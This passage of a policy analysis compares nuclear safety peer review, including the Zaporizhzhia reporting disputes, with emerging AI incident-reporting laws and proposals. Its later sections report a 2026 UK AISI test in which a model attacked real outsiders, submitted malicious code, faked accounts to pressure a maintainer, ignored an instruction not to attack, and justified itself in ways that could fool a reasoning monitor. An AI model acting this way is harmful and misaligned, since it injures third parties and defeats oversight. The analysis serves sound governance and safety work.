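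The power cut of 14 April shows how hard it has become to analyse events at the plant. The plant's Russian managers attributed it to a problem with a line that carries backup power to the site. Ukraine's grid operator told the IAEA that attacks on the grid had caused a local voltage drop at around the same time. The two accounts are compatible, but each side had only part of the evidence. Normally, the operator would assemble the evidence and the regulator would check it. In this case, only the IAEA was receiving information from both sides.

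Russia and Ukraine also dispute some of the reports made to the IAEA. In late April Russia told the agency that a drone had killed a person at a transport workshop near the plant, and called this a threat to nuclear safety. Ukraine replied that satellite images showed trenches and military equipment there, and that the plant was unaffected. Russia put the workshop 4.5 kilometres from the plant, but Bellona places the published coordinates about 1.5 kilometres away.

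### What one party can block

Article 25 requires the parties to adopt their public Summary Report "by consensus". They cannot override an objection by vote, so one determined party can block a sentence or the whole report.

Russia can therefore block any text that blames it for occupying the plant, and Ukraine can block any text that treats the plant as Russian. If neither gives way, there is no Summary Report.

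Despite this veto, delegates can raise the subject, and governments can publish their own statements, as Britain and the EU states did. The parties can also put statements in the President's Report, a separate and more detailed account of the meeting.

Only a Country Group's own members have to agree to its findings. The draw had put Russia and Ukraine in different groups for 2026, so neither could block the findings on the other.

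### The summaries of 2023 and 2026

The pandemic had prevented the eighth review meeting in 2020, so the parties combined it with the ninth and met in Vienna from 20 to 31 March 2023. Eighty-one of the 91 parties attended, the highest participation up to then.

The parties agreed on a Summary Report in 2023 despite the war. The published text is marked "Final", and the IAEA's *Review Meeting of Convention on Nuclear Safety Identifies Shared Priorities* (2023) says the second week included the adoption of the Summary Report and the President's Report.

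In CNSC's *Joint Statement* (2023), published by the Canadian regulator, 41 parties, including Ukraine, the United States and Britain, regretted that the Summary Report "does not accurately reflect" the discussions, held in every Country Group, of Russia's invasion and its seizure of the plant. Any of the 41 could have blocked the text, so they evidently preferred a weak summary to having none.

The Contracting Parties dealt with the war differently in the two summaries:

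| | March 2023 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Why one party could only partly meet its obligations | Armed conflict in the country | Loss of control of an installation because of armed conflict |
| Ukraine | Named in a heading and several paragraphs | Named only in the list of participants |
| The Zaporizhzhia plant | Not mentioned | Mentioned as "ZNPP" in a footnote |
| Russia's part in the war | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
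| The dispute over reporting | Not mentioned | The footnote refers to statements in the President's Report |

The footnote in the 2026 summary reads: "Some Contracting Parties made disagreeing statements on the reporting on ZNPP." It does not identify whose reporting they disagreed with, so Ukraine's supporters can read it as a rejection of Russia's report, and Russia can read it as a record that states disagree. This ambiguity probably made the footnote easier to accept. VATESI, the Lithuanian regulator, told the public much more plainly that one country had lost control of Zaporizhzhia and that others disagreed with the reference to the plant in another country's report.

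The 2026 text is a small improvement for Ukraine, because "loss of control" describes the problem at the plant much better than a general reference to armed conflict. The European states welcomed the mention, but European regulators had wanted much more. Two weeks before the meeting, ENSREG and WENRA's *Statement on the safety of the Ukraine’s civil nuclear installations* (2026) called it a unique occasion to "clearly state and record" that Russia's aggression endangers nuclear safety in the region. The parties did not record that in the summary. They also did not use the summary to reject Russia's reporting, although Britain had asked them to.

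### The ordinary reviews of Russia and Ukraine

Both countries went through the ordinary review in 2026. They sent their national reports on time, asked written questions, answered those they received and gave presentations. Their Country Groups then agreed on findings for each.

Ukraine asked 276 questions, about 5% of the total and more than three times the average for parties that asked any. Russia gave one of the three presentations at a session for all the parties on strengthening national regulators.

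Russia and Ukraine also took part in the 2023 review meeting, although Ukraine submitted its report late. In its presentation, Ukraine identified the invasion's effect on its ability to meet its obligations as a challenge.

Technical work with Russia also continued outside the Convention. In September 2025, the Russian regulator, Rostekhnadzor, was discussing preparations to host an IAEA regulatory review mission in 2026 (Rostekhnadzor, 2025).

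Participation does not prove that a review was good, though. In 2023 the parties complained that some answers to written questions had no "technical substance", but they did not name the countries responsible. Unless Russia publishes its Country Review Report, outsiders will find it hard to learn whether Russia's group discussed the occupied plant or how Russia replied.

### Did keeping politics out help?

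In 2023 Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, suggested that the parties ask whether the existing safety instruments were fit for purpose in wartime. By 2026 he was more cautious, telling them to take geopolitical issues to "appropriate fora" and not let them undermine the technical review. Faizan Mansoor, the meeting's president, also wanted a non-political atmosphere, partly because it would help the parties agree on a Summary Report.

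This approach has some merit because Russia has a large nuclear programme and builds reactors abroad, so its neighbours and customers benefit from being able to question it. Russia might have stopped attending if the other countries had insisted on condemning it in the summary.

Politics still entered the review meetings. The parties discussed the invasion in every Country Group in 2023, and in 2026 it took up a significant share of the negotiations over the Summary Report, according to ASNR. The technical reviews went ahead anyway. The groups do most of their work in the first week, before the argument over the summary, so if the parties had failed to agree, they would have lost a nine-page document, but the reviews would already have happened. Restraint probably did more to save the document, and perhaps Russia's future participation, than to protect that year's technical work.

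In 2023 the parties also postponed a decision on the credentials of Myanmar's representatives until they had guidance from a political body, the UN General Assembly. The Assembly had rejected Russia's annexation five months earlier, so the parties could have followed it on who should report on Zaporizhzhia. But Russia had an obvious reason to block that, whereas Myanmar did not attend the meeting.

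The criticism that the review left the gravest safety problem unanswered is largely right. ENSREG and WENRA call the war the largest threat to nuclear safety worldwide. In 2023 the parties responded by encouraging one another to make contingency plans for extraordinary circumstances such as Covid-19, natural disasters and armed conflicts. This is sensible advice for Ukraine's neighbours, but it places no demands on Russia, whose army is at the plant.

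But a stronger text might have achieved little. The IAEA's General Conference, which can decide by vote, called in September 2023 for the plant's immediate return to full Ukrainian control (IAEA, 2025), but Russia kept the plant.

An agreed description of the plant's condition would have been a more realistic aim. ENSREG and WENRA share the IAEA's view that the plant cannot return to normal operation because of problems with cooling water, off-site power, overdue maintenance, staffing and spare parts. The parties could have acknowledged these problems without deciding whose plant it is. Russia might have blocked this too, because it has been preparing the plant for operation.

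Ukraine's supporters could also try to call an extraordinary meeting, which needs a majority of the parties rather than consensus. The 41 parties that signed the 2023 statement were five short of a majority at the time. In 2026 the European and British statements had the support of 39 parties between them, 11 short of a majority. Even if Ukraine's supporters won the vote, Russia could block the meeting's public conclusions under Article 25.

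Most of the practical work goes through the IAEA, which keeps experts at the plant. In September 2026 the agency announced a seventh local ceasefire to let crews clear mines and repair a power line. World Nuclear News' *Local ceasefire in place for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026) quotes Grossi as saying both sides had "engaged constructively". The agency also holds direct talks with Russia about the plant, and Atom Media's *Interagency consultations between Russia and the IAEA on Zaporozhskaya NPP* (2026) reports a 13th round in July 2026, attended by the heads of Russia's state nuclear company and its regulator.

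These arrangements are more useful to the plant than anything in either Summary Report, probably because both sides can accept a repaired power line without agreeing on who owns the reactors. Ukraine has also proposed changing the IAEA's statute so that members can limit the rights of aggressor states that violate nuclear safety principles, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine calls on world to stop Russia’s nuclear blackmail on Chornobyl anniversary* (2026). That would give the agency a penalty the Convention lacks, but the IAEA could lose its access to the plant if it used it.

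The danger has continued to grow since the review. *Ukraine nuclear accident risk soars ahead of Trump summit with Putin, Xi* (Trapnell, 2026) reported in November that three organisations of regulators, representing 38 countries, had warned that Ukraine's electricity grid could fail completely, which could threaten all the country's nuclear facilities.

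## Which AI incidents must be reported today, and to whom

Nuclear operators have reported safety events to national regulators for decades, but AI developers' reporting duties are new, and some have not started. As of December 2026, developers of the most capable AI models must report serious incidents to the European Union's AI Office and to the state of California. New York's rule starts on 1 January 2027. The EU's wider rule, which covers AI in sensitive uses such as hiring and policing, starts to take effect in December 2027. None of these laws requires a government outside the EU to share what it learns with other countries.

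### What counts as an AI incident

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, defined an AI incident in 2024 as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be an injury, a disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or of certain legal protections, or damage to property, communities or the environment. If an event could plausibly lead to such harm but has not, the OECD calls it a hazard.

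The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" with a similar list but a higher threshold. Injury and damage to property or the environment must be serious, and disruption of infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined.

California's definition is much narrower. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, a "critical safety incident" is one of four things:

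- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and a person is hurt or killed as a result.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in one of a few specified ways.
- A developer loses control of a model, and a person is hurt or killed.
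- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour do not count.

Four invented examples show how far apart the definitions are:

| Event | EU | California | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy a leading model's weights, and nobody is hurt | Report within 5 days, under a voluntary code | No report | Probably a hazard |
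| A chatbot contributes to one user's death | Report within 10 days, under the same code | Probably no report | Incident |
| Hiring software unlawfully rejects applicants because of their ethnicity | Report within 15 days, once the rule for high-risk systems applies | No report | Incident |
| A model deceives its developer to avoid monitoring, and nobody is hurt | Probably no separate report | Report within 15 days if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Probably a hazard |

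The last example is the only one where California requires more than the EU. It is also the closest either set of rules comes to the nuclear approach, in which operators report many events that harmed nobody. An AI equivalent of the Forsmark event, in which half the safeguards failed and the other half worked, would often not require a report in either place.

### The main duties

| | EU: most capable models | EU: high-risk systems | California | New York |
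|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 2 August 2025 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who reports | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Companies that put the systems on the market | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Developers of frontier models |
| Trigger | Serious incident | Serious incident | Critical safety incident | Safety incident, with key terms close to California's |
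| Deadline | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | 2, 10 or 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger |
| Recipient | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Authority of the country where the incident happened, or the AI Office for some systems | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour rule, a suitable authority such as the police | Department of Financial Services |
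| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Set by national law; up to the same amounts for systems the AI Office supervises | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

### The EU's rule for the most capable models

Article 55 of the AI Act, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires developers to track, document and report serious incidents, along with possible corrective measures. This duty took effect in August 2025. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows that Article 101, which allows fines, was left out of the rules that started then. It has applied only since August 2026.

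The Act sets no deadline in days, but a code of practice published by the European Commission (2025) does so for companies that choose to sign it. They have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The initial report covers what happened, who was harmed, how the model was involved and what the company is doing about it. The company then sends an update at least every four weeks, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of resolving the incident.

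An incident counts as resolved once the developer has taken corrective measures, and the code sets no deadline for them. A developer could therefore submit its root cause analysis much later than an American nuclear operator, which has 60 days for its detailed report. The four-weekly updates at least keep the AI Office informed about the case.

A harder problem is that the developer may not know an incident has happened. A nuclear operator has staff in the control room when a pump fails, but an AI company's model may cause harm in a stranger's home or on another company's servers. Signatories therefore agree to look through police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, and to tell users and other companies how to report incidents to them. The deadlines start when a company becomes aware that its model was involved. This is reasonable, but it gives companies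 that investigate slowly more time to report.

The code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Signatories have to report data on near misses only when the data seem connected to a serious incident they are already reporting, so the AI Office will mostly hear about warning signs after someone has been harmed.

In November 2025 the Commission published a form for these reports, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. The Commission also said that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This assurance serves a similar purpose to the "just culture" that the IAEA recommends inside nuclear plants, although the AI developer reports to an authority that can fine it.

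### The EU's postponed rule for high-risk systems

The rule for high-risk systems is closer to nuclear practice, because it requires an investigation as well as a report. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 73*, the company must investigate the incident without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect later work on the causes. This precaution is sensible for software, because installing an update could destroy the evidence. The national authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report.

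The general deadline is 15 days, but it is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement" of the law. A company can send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

All this was due to start in August 2026. In July 2026 the European Union postponed most of the rules on high-risk systems through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), because technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up their national authorities. The postponed rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, education and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws.

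The reporting duty in Article 73 seems to apply only from the later dates. The EU did not postpone the chapter that contains Article 73, so read alone, the article has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the article that determines which systems are high-risk does not apply until the later dates. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page by Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, also gives the later dates for the reporting duty.

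Many older systems will stay exempt from the duty for longer. If a company puts a system on the market before the relevant date, the rules cover it only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change. By contrast, the nuclear convention covered existing reactors as soon as a state joined.

The July regulation also changed who receives some of the reports. A report generally goes to the AI Office if the same company or corporate group develops both the high-risk system and the general-purpose model underneath it, or if the system is built into a very large online platform. The AI Office must then pass the information to the country where the company or its legal representative is based. If an Irish-based company's system injured someone in Portugal, the regulation would require the AI Office to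 tell Ireland but not Portugal. Someone would probably tell Portugal anyway, but the drafters could easily have required it.

### California and New York

California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which normally deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, receives the reports under SB 53. Members of the public can report incidents through the same secure website, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The office must review what developers send, but it is much weaker than a nuclear regulator because SB 53 gives it no power to inspect a developer, order a correction or take a model out of use.

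Only the state's attorney general can seek the fine, and only from developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller developers have the same duty to report but face no fine under SB 53 if they don't. Even for the smallest company that can be fined, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue, whereas EU fines can reach 3% or more. A company that feared lawsuits or bad publicity might find it cheaper to risk the Californian fine than to report, although hiding an incident that later came out could cost it much more.

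The reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the office must produce an annual report for the legislature and the governor with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed. The annual report will probably be of limited use for learning from those incidents. Few companies train models this large, so the office may have to leave out most of the technical detail to keep a developer anonymous, and other developers would need that detail to avoid the same failure.

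New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and the final version in March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments brought the act closer to California's law, after the governor complained that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that some differences remain. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and the reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which can write its own rules. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, which describes the version signed in December, lists fines of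 up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

New York's version suits an emergency better, and the department's power to write rules makes it more like a regulator. But a developer usually can't explain a complicated failure within three days, so how much can be learned from the reports will depend on what the department asks for afterwards.

### China's rules on content and cybersecurity

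The closest Chinese rules deal more with illegal content and cybersecurity than with dangerous behaviour by AI models. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to stop generating any illegal content they discover, remove it, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities.

A broader Chinese rule on cybersecurity incidents took effect on 1 November 2025. It requires companies that own or run networks, including AI companies, to report attacks, defects and failures that reach a set level of seriousness. The reports go mainly to the internet regulator and the police. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report, almost as short as the 45 minutes that Slovakia gives its nuclear operator, and most other companies have four hours. Companies that conceal an incident face heavier punishment if serious harm follows.

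Theft of model weights or a long failure of a popular chatbot could well fall under this rule. A model deceiving its developer without damaging a network or its data probably would not. China has the fastest deadlines of any of these systems, but they apply to a different set of events.

### The OECD's common format

One serious failure of a leading AI model could soon require reports to authorities in Brussels, California, New York and Beijing, each with its own deadline and definition of a reportable incident. In February 2025, the OECD published a common reporting framework to make such reports easier to compare. It has 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. They cover, among other things, what happened, how severe the harm was, who suffered it, which industry was involved, and known details of the model and its data.

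The framework is a format that governments can choose to use. It doesn't oblige any company or state to report. The European Commission (2025) wrote in draft guidance on Article 73 that the EU's rules seek to align with the framework "wherever possible". The guidance was due to be final by August 2025, but the Latvian central bank still listed it as a draft after the July 2026 changes.

A shared format would make AI incident reports easier to compare than the Slovak and American nuclear reports, but it would not remove differences in reporting thresholds. If California collects reports only of catastrophes and near-catastrophes while the EU also collects reports of unlawful hiring decisions, their totals will measure different things even if they use the same form.

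The OECD also runs a public database, the AI Incidents Monitor, which collects incidents from news stories. Anyone can search it, which is an advantage over the restricted nuclear system. But journalists rarely know why a model failed, so the database has nothing like the analysis of causes in the nuclear system's reports. The OECD also does not hold meetings where governments question each other about incidents in the database.

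### The Hiroshima Process questionnaire

The G7 countries began the Hiroshima Process in 2023 and agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD launched a reporting framework to track how organisations apply the code. They fill in a questionnaire on topics such as how they identify risks, secure their models and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. About 20 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had answered by the end of April 2025.

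In some ways this resembles the national reports under the nuclear convention. Participants all answer the same questions, describe procedures more than events, and assess themselves. Their answers are public from the start, whereas most national reports for the 2026 nuclear review came out only after the meeting.

The large difference is that states question one another's nuclear reports, while an AI company does not have to answer questions about the incident procedures it describes in the questionnaire, and the OECD does not audit its answers. Journalists, researchers and rival companies can still point out a false or empty answer, but the company can ignore them. The questions are also about how a company handles incidents in general, so it could answer all of them fully without mentioning an incident that had happened.

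### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the only one of these instruments with a regular meeting of states. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the EU. Its convention requires parties to ensure that AI use is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Countries outside the Council can also join. The United States, Canada and Japan have signed, but China took no part in the negotiations.

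Signing the convention does not bind a state to carry it out. The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, have ratified it. It did not have enough ratifications at the end of 2025.

Under Article 24, each party must report to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that. Even a state that joined in 2026 would therefore have until 2028 to send its first report. The convention sets no interval for later reports, while the nuclear convention allows no more than three years between review meetings. The Conference decides the format and process for reporting.

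The Conference can make recommendations on how to interpret and apply the convention, and can help parties exchange information and settle disputes amicably. It could use these powers to set up a review much like the nuclear one, with written questions and agreed findings. But the convention does not guarantee such a review and, unlike the nuclear convention, gives parties no right to discuss one another's reports.

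It also lacks anything like Article 19. Parties must adopt measures to identify, document, monitor and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, but they do not have to make companies report incidents to an authority. The parties' own reports will probably be about laws and policies. The convention does not cover national defence, and it lets parties exempt activities that protect national security. For private companies, each party can either apply the convention's duties directly or take other appropriate measures.

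### Which links of the nuclear chain exist

The nuclear chain has three links: reports to a regulator, lessons shared abroad and review by other states. The AI instruments cover them very unevenly:

| Instrument | Developer reports to an authority | Lessons go to other countries | Other states review the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, most capable models | Yes | Only within the EU | No |
| EU, high-risk systems | From December 2027 | Only within the EU | No |
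| California's SB 53 | Yes, but the recipient cannot order corrections | No duty | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | No duty | No |
| China's rules | Yes, for illegal content and cybersecurity | No duty | No |
| OECD framework | No duty | Shared format and a public database of news reports | No |
| Hiroshima questionnaire | No; companies publish general answers | Public, but about procedures | No |
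| Council of Europe convention | No duty | Encouraged | Possible, once parties begin to report |

The EU has gone furthest in requiring authorities to share incident information. National authorities must immediately notify the Commission of any serious incident, whether or not they have acted on it. This is stricter than the nuclear convention, which lets each state decide which experience is important enough to share. But the duty applies only between member states and the EU's own institutions. It does not extend to the United States or China, where companies develop most of the leading models.

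A peer review of states would be especially awkward for the United States. Usually only national governments and a few organisations such as the EU can join treaties, so the federal government would have to answer other countries' questions about incidents that American companies had reported to California or New York. Under SB 53, California may send its reports to the federal government but does not have to, and officials must "strongly consider" trade secrets and security before they do. An American delegation could therefore arrive at a review meeting without having seen the reports other countries most wanted to ask about.

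## Whether peer review without sanctions would work for sharing AI incidents

Nuclear-style peer review could probably help governments learn from one another's AI incidents, but only if the countries that host the leading developers first give a regulator the power to find out what happened. It would do much less against a government that wanted to hide an incident. Few researchers have proposed this exact method. Most want either a looser arrangement, such as a confidential channel between two governments, or a much stricter one, such as a treaty with compulsory audits.

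### What researchers have proposed

The loosest plan is for the United States and China. *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, a short policy brief, would have each government tell the other within 48 hours when an AI system kills or seriously harms more than one person, causes losses above $200,000, or disrupts critical infrastructure for over an hour. A joint working group of developers from both countries would review the reports. The brief recommends voluntary, confidential and non-punitive reporting because the two governments distrust each other and might otherwise fear retribution. It also argues for sharing because one government could mistake the other's AI failure for a deliberate attack, a reason with no close parallel in nuclear power.

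Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a much stricter treaty. It would cover every model trained with more than a set amount of compute and require audits of the model and of the developer's security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. They note that harm from AI crosses borders and that competition could lead states to neglect safety. Checking compliance would also require cooperation, because the supply chain for AI hardware is global.

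A third approach starts with national law. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes that American developers write a "national security case" before they release a model. This is a structured argument that the model does not pose a serious threat, such as helping people carry out cyberattacks. Any event that weakens a claim in the argument would count as an incident, and the developer would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours. The agency could then examine the model and require all relevant developers to improve their safeguards.

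Ortega draws directly on nuclear safety, using the NRC's incident rules as one of several models. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) studies nuclear power and eight other industries. Scholefield and colleagues draw on nuclear safety a little, citing the IAEA's visits to assess safety culture. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) is the closest match, because it names the Convention and its peer reviews as a precedent. Its project leaders came from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Cambridge, so the idea has at least some support among Chinese experts.

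Most writing about an "IAEA for AI" focuses on the agency's weapons inspections, known as safeguards. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looks for AI equivalents of 24 safeguards tools. She rates voluntary reporting as moderately feasible, but a compulsory inventory of data centre hardware as much less so, because no international body has the power to demand one. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, mentions the agency's work on incidents only briefly, in connection with emergencies.

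This difference affects which criticisms of the nuclear analogy apply. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear precedents and collects the usual objections: AI has many more uses than a nuclear weapon, it is digital and hard to detect, companies do much of the research, experts disagree about the risks, and the technology changes quickly. Difficulty of detection is a serious problem for a treaty that restricts AI development, because a government could hide a forbidden project. It matters less for sharing incidents, since most of the relevant companies already advertise their models. The objections about the speed of change and the role of companies are harder to dismiss for incident sharing.

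### The July 2026 test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within a government department, tests leading models for dangerous abilities. In late July 2026 it was measuring how well seven models could solve a cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network. To see the most they could do, it had given them internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against misuse. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, a model took action against real people or organisations outside the exercise in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those runs to the company's model Claude Mythos 5. The other involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

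In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour. Out-Law, a law firm's news service, reports that AISI briefed the National Cyber Security Centre and other authorities the same day. AISI published its account a week later.

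In this incident, as at Forsmark, some safeguards were missing or failed, others held, and nobody was harmed. The incident therefore probably falls below the reporting thresholds in California and the EU. It would also fall below the threshold in the US-China proposal and outside Ortega's plan, which covers only models in public use. An Article 19-style duty would cover it if the list of reportable events included near misses, as the IAEA's guide recommends for nuclear plants.

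| Step | What the duty would require | Who would receive the report | What other countries could ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report | AISI reports that a model under test has attacked outsiders | A British AI regulator, which does not yet exist | Why did nobody notice for three days? |
| Developer's report | Anthropic reports how its model behaved | An American regulator with a wider remit than California's emergency office | Had the company's models done this before? |
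| Analysis | AISI examines the test, and Anthropic examines the model | Both regulators | Has anyone outside the company examined the training? |
| Correction | AISI changes its tests, and Anthropic changes its training | Both regulators | Do newer models behave better, or do they recognise tests? |
| Sharing | Britain and the United States pass on the lessons | Other regulators, developers and testers | Which of them changed something as a result? |

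The table lists two regulators because the incident had no single operator. A nuclear plant has one licence holder and normally one state responsible for it. Here, AISI, a British government body, ran a model that Anthropic, an American company, had trained, and the target could have been anywhere. AISI controlled the test, but only Anthropic could examine the training. A regulator in the same department as AISI would also have had the awkward job of regulating another part of its own department.

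The analysis went well without any treaty. AISI and Anthropic both published detailed reports on 23 October. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI reran the situation with simulated responses and gave Mythos 5 increasing evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Even with 16 additions to its notes, the model continued the attack in every sample. When AISI added an explicit instruction not to attack, the model continued in 3 of 25 samples. Yet when AISI asked it directly, the model usually said that the attack would harm a real person.

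Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's safety training may work better when a model answers questions than when it pursues a long and difficult task. They could not test this without detailed information about the training. An agency with the powers Ortega proposes might have obtained that information. Foreign reviewers could not obtain it, but they could ask the American government whether anyone had.

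The lesson most worth sharing is that the bad reasoning behind an attack can also defeat a monitor meant to detect it, which is close to a common cause failure. Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by stating, on poor grounds, that its targets were simulated. Anthropic found the same problem in a separate incident, in which the model attacked real systems during one of the company's own tests. One type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed this attack by accepting the model's explanation. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour in tests.

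It is harder to tell whether the corrections have worked. AISI now requires its staff to justify giving a model internet access, and it is introducing live monitoring of its tests. A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked in AISI's reruns, but Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often reasons that somebody may be testing it. A country that reported only the lower attack rate would be telling the truth, but a good reviewer would ask whether the model had suspected a test.

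In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into real systems during a cybersecurity test that a misconfiguration had left connected to the internet. If AISI had known about this incident, it might have reconsidered its own use of open internet access before July. But Anthropic did not find the incident until August, so a duty to report known incidents would have made no difference, though a duty to look for them might have. This is a good reason to copy the requirement in Article 19(vii) for a programme that collects and analyses experience.

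### Whether governments can get the facts

A national report can contain only the incidents that the government knows about. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) has 105 records on the reporting of serious AI incidents, and 78 of them show that no rule exists. The other 27 describe provisions that either require or recommend some kind of reporting. Britain has 44 provisions across the study's four areas of AI policy, but only two on serious incidents.

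Without legal powers, governments depend on agreements with companies. Anthropic has given METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wide access to transcripts and staff for an investigation of Anthropic's own incidents, but the agreement runs for eight weeks and both sides must consent to extend it. A less cooperative company could refuse to give any access.

The best reply to this objection is that a treaty can require governments to create the regulators it needs. The nuclear convention did this, and Chinese and Pakistani officials credited it with strengthening their regulators. An AI treaty would also need strong regulators in fewer countries, because only a few host developers of leading models.

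This reply is only partly convincing. The largest nuclear countries already had regulators with years of experience by 1994, so the Convention mostly strengthened existing institutions. An AI treaty would have to get some regulators created from scratch, in countries where developers have a lot of political influence. Giving countries a year or two after joining to set up a regulator would be more realistic than requiring one for entry, but if they missed that deadline, the reviews would consist mainly of governments repeating what companies had told them.

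### Whether rivals would be candid

Sweden lost nothing to its competitors by explaining the faulty wiring at Forsmark, but a report on an AI incident could reveal a new method of attack, a weakness in a model that others could exploit, or how advanced a country's models have become. Hatz describes a similar problem in American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety. Sharing complex technologies required close technical contact and a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

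Governments can reduce this risk by sharing causes and corrections without the details of an attack. AISI and Anthropic similarly let a few researchers read the full transcripts during their investigation and gave a larger group redacted copies. That worked between an allied government and a company that wanted to cooperate. The United States and China would probably share much less, though even a short report that a certain kind of monitor had failed could be useful.

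Governments also have a reason to be frank about AI incidents that does not apply to nuclear operators. If the project that Mythos 5 attacked had belonged to a Chinese company, Chinese investigators might have traced the attack to a British government computer. Britain would have wanted a trusted way to explain quickly that nobody had ordered it. This is the best argument for the bilateral channel, but it applies mainly to incidents the other side can see, and gives a government little reason to disclose a failure that stayed inside a laboratory.

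Candour also depends on companies, which may fear fines or lawsuits. Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems both encourage learning and hold companies to account, because a company that expects a penalty is less likely to volunteer information. They propose separate systems for the two purposes. The American nuclear industry already divides its reports this way between the NRC and INPO. An AI treaty could copy that division, ideally with better access for the regulator.

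Anthropic's reports on its own incidents show that even a willing company can get its first account wrong. On 30 July it described three incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. After a deeper analysis, Anthropic concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models said.

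Anthropic found the January incident, which its first search had missed, while assembling transcripts for METR. It then widened its search from about 141,000 transcripts to about 481 million and found no other case as serious. The discovery is some of the best evidence that review without sanctions could work for AI, because METR had no power to punish the company, yet preparing material for it led to the finding. American officials told GAO that writing their nuclear reports for foreign colleagues had a similar benefit.

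However, METR has much better access than a foreign delegation would. Reviewers under a treaty would read a government's summary of a company's account, and either the company or the government could leave something out. Russia and Ukraine have shown that hostile states will attend reviews and answer questions, but not that they will answer frankly. The objection is stronger than the replies here, so a treaty should rely as little as possible on voluntary disclosures between rivals.

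### Whether a three-year cycle is too slow

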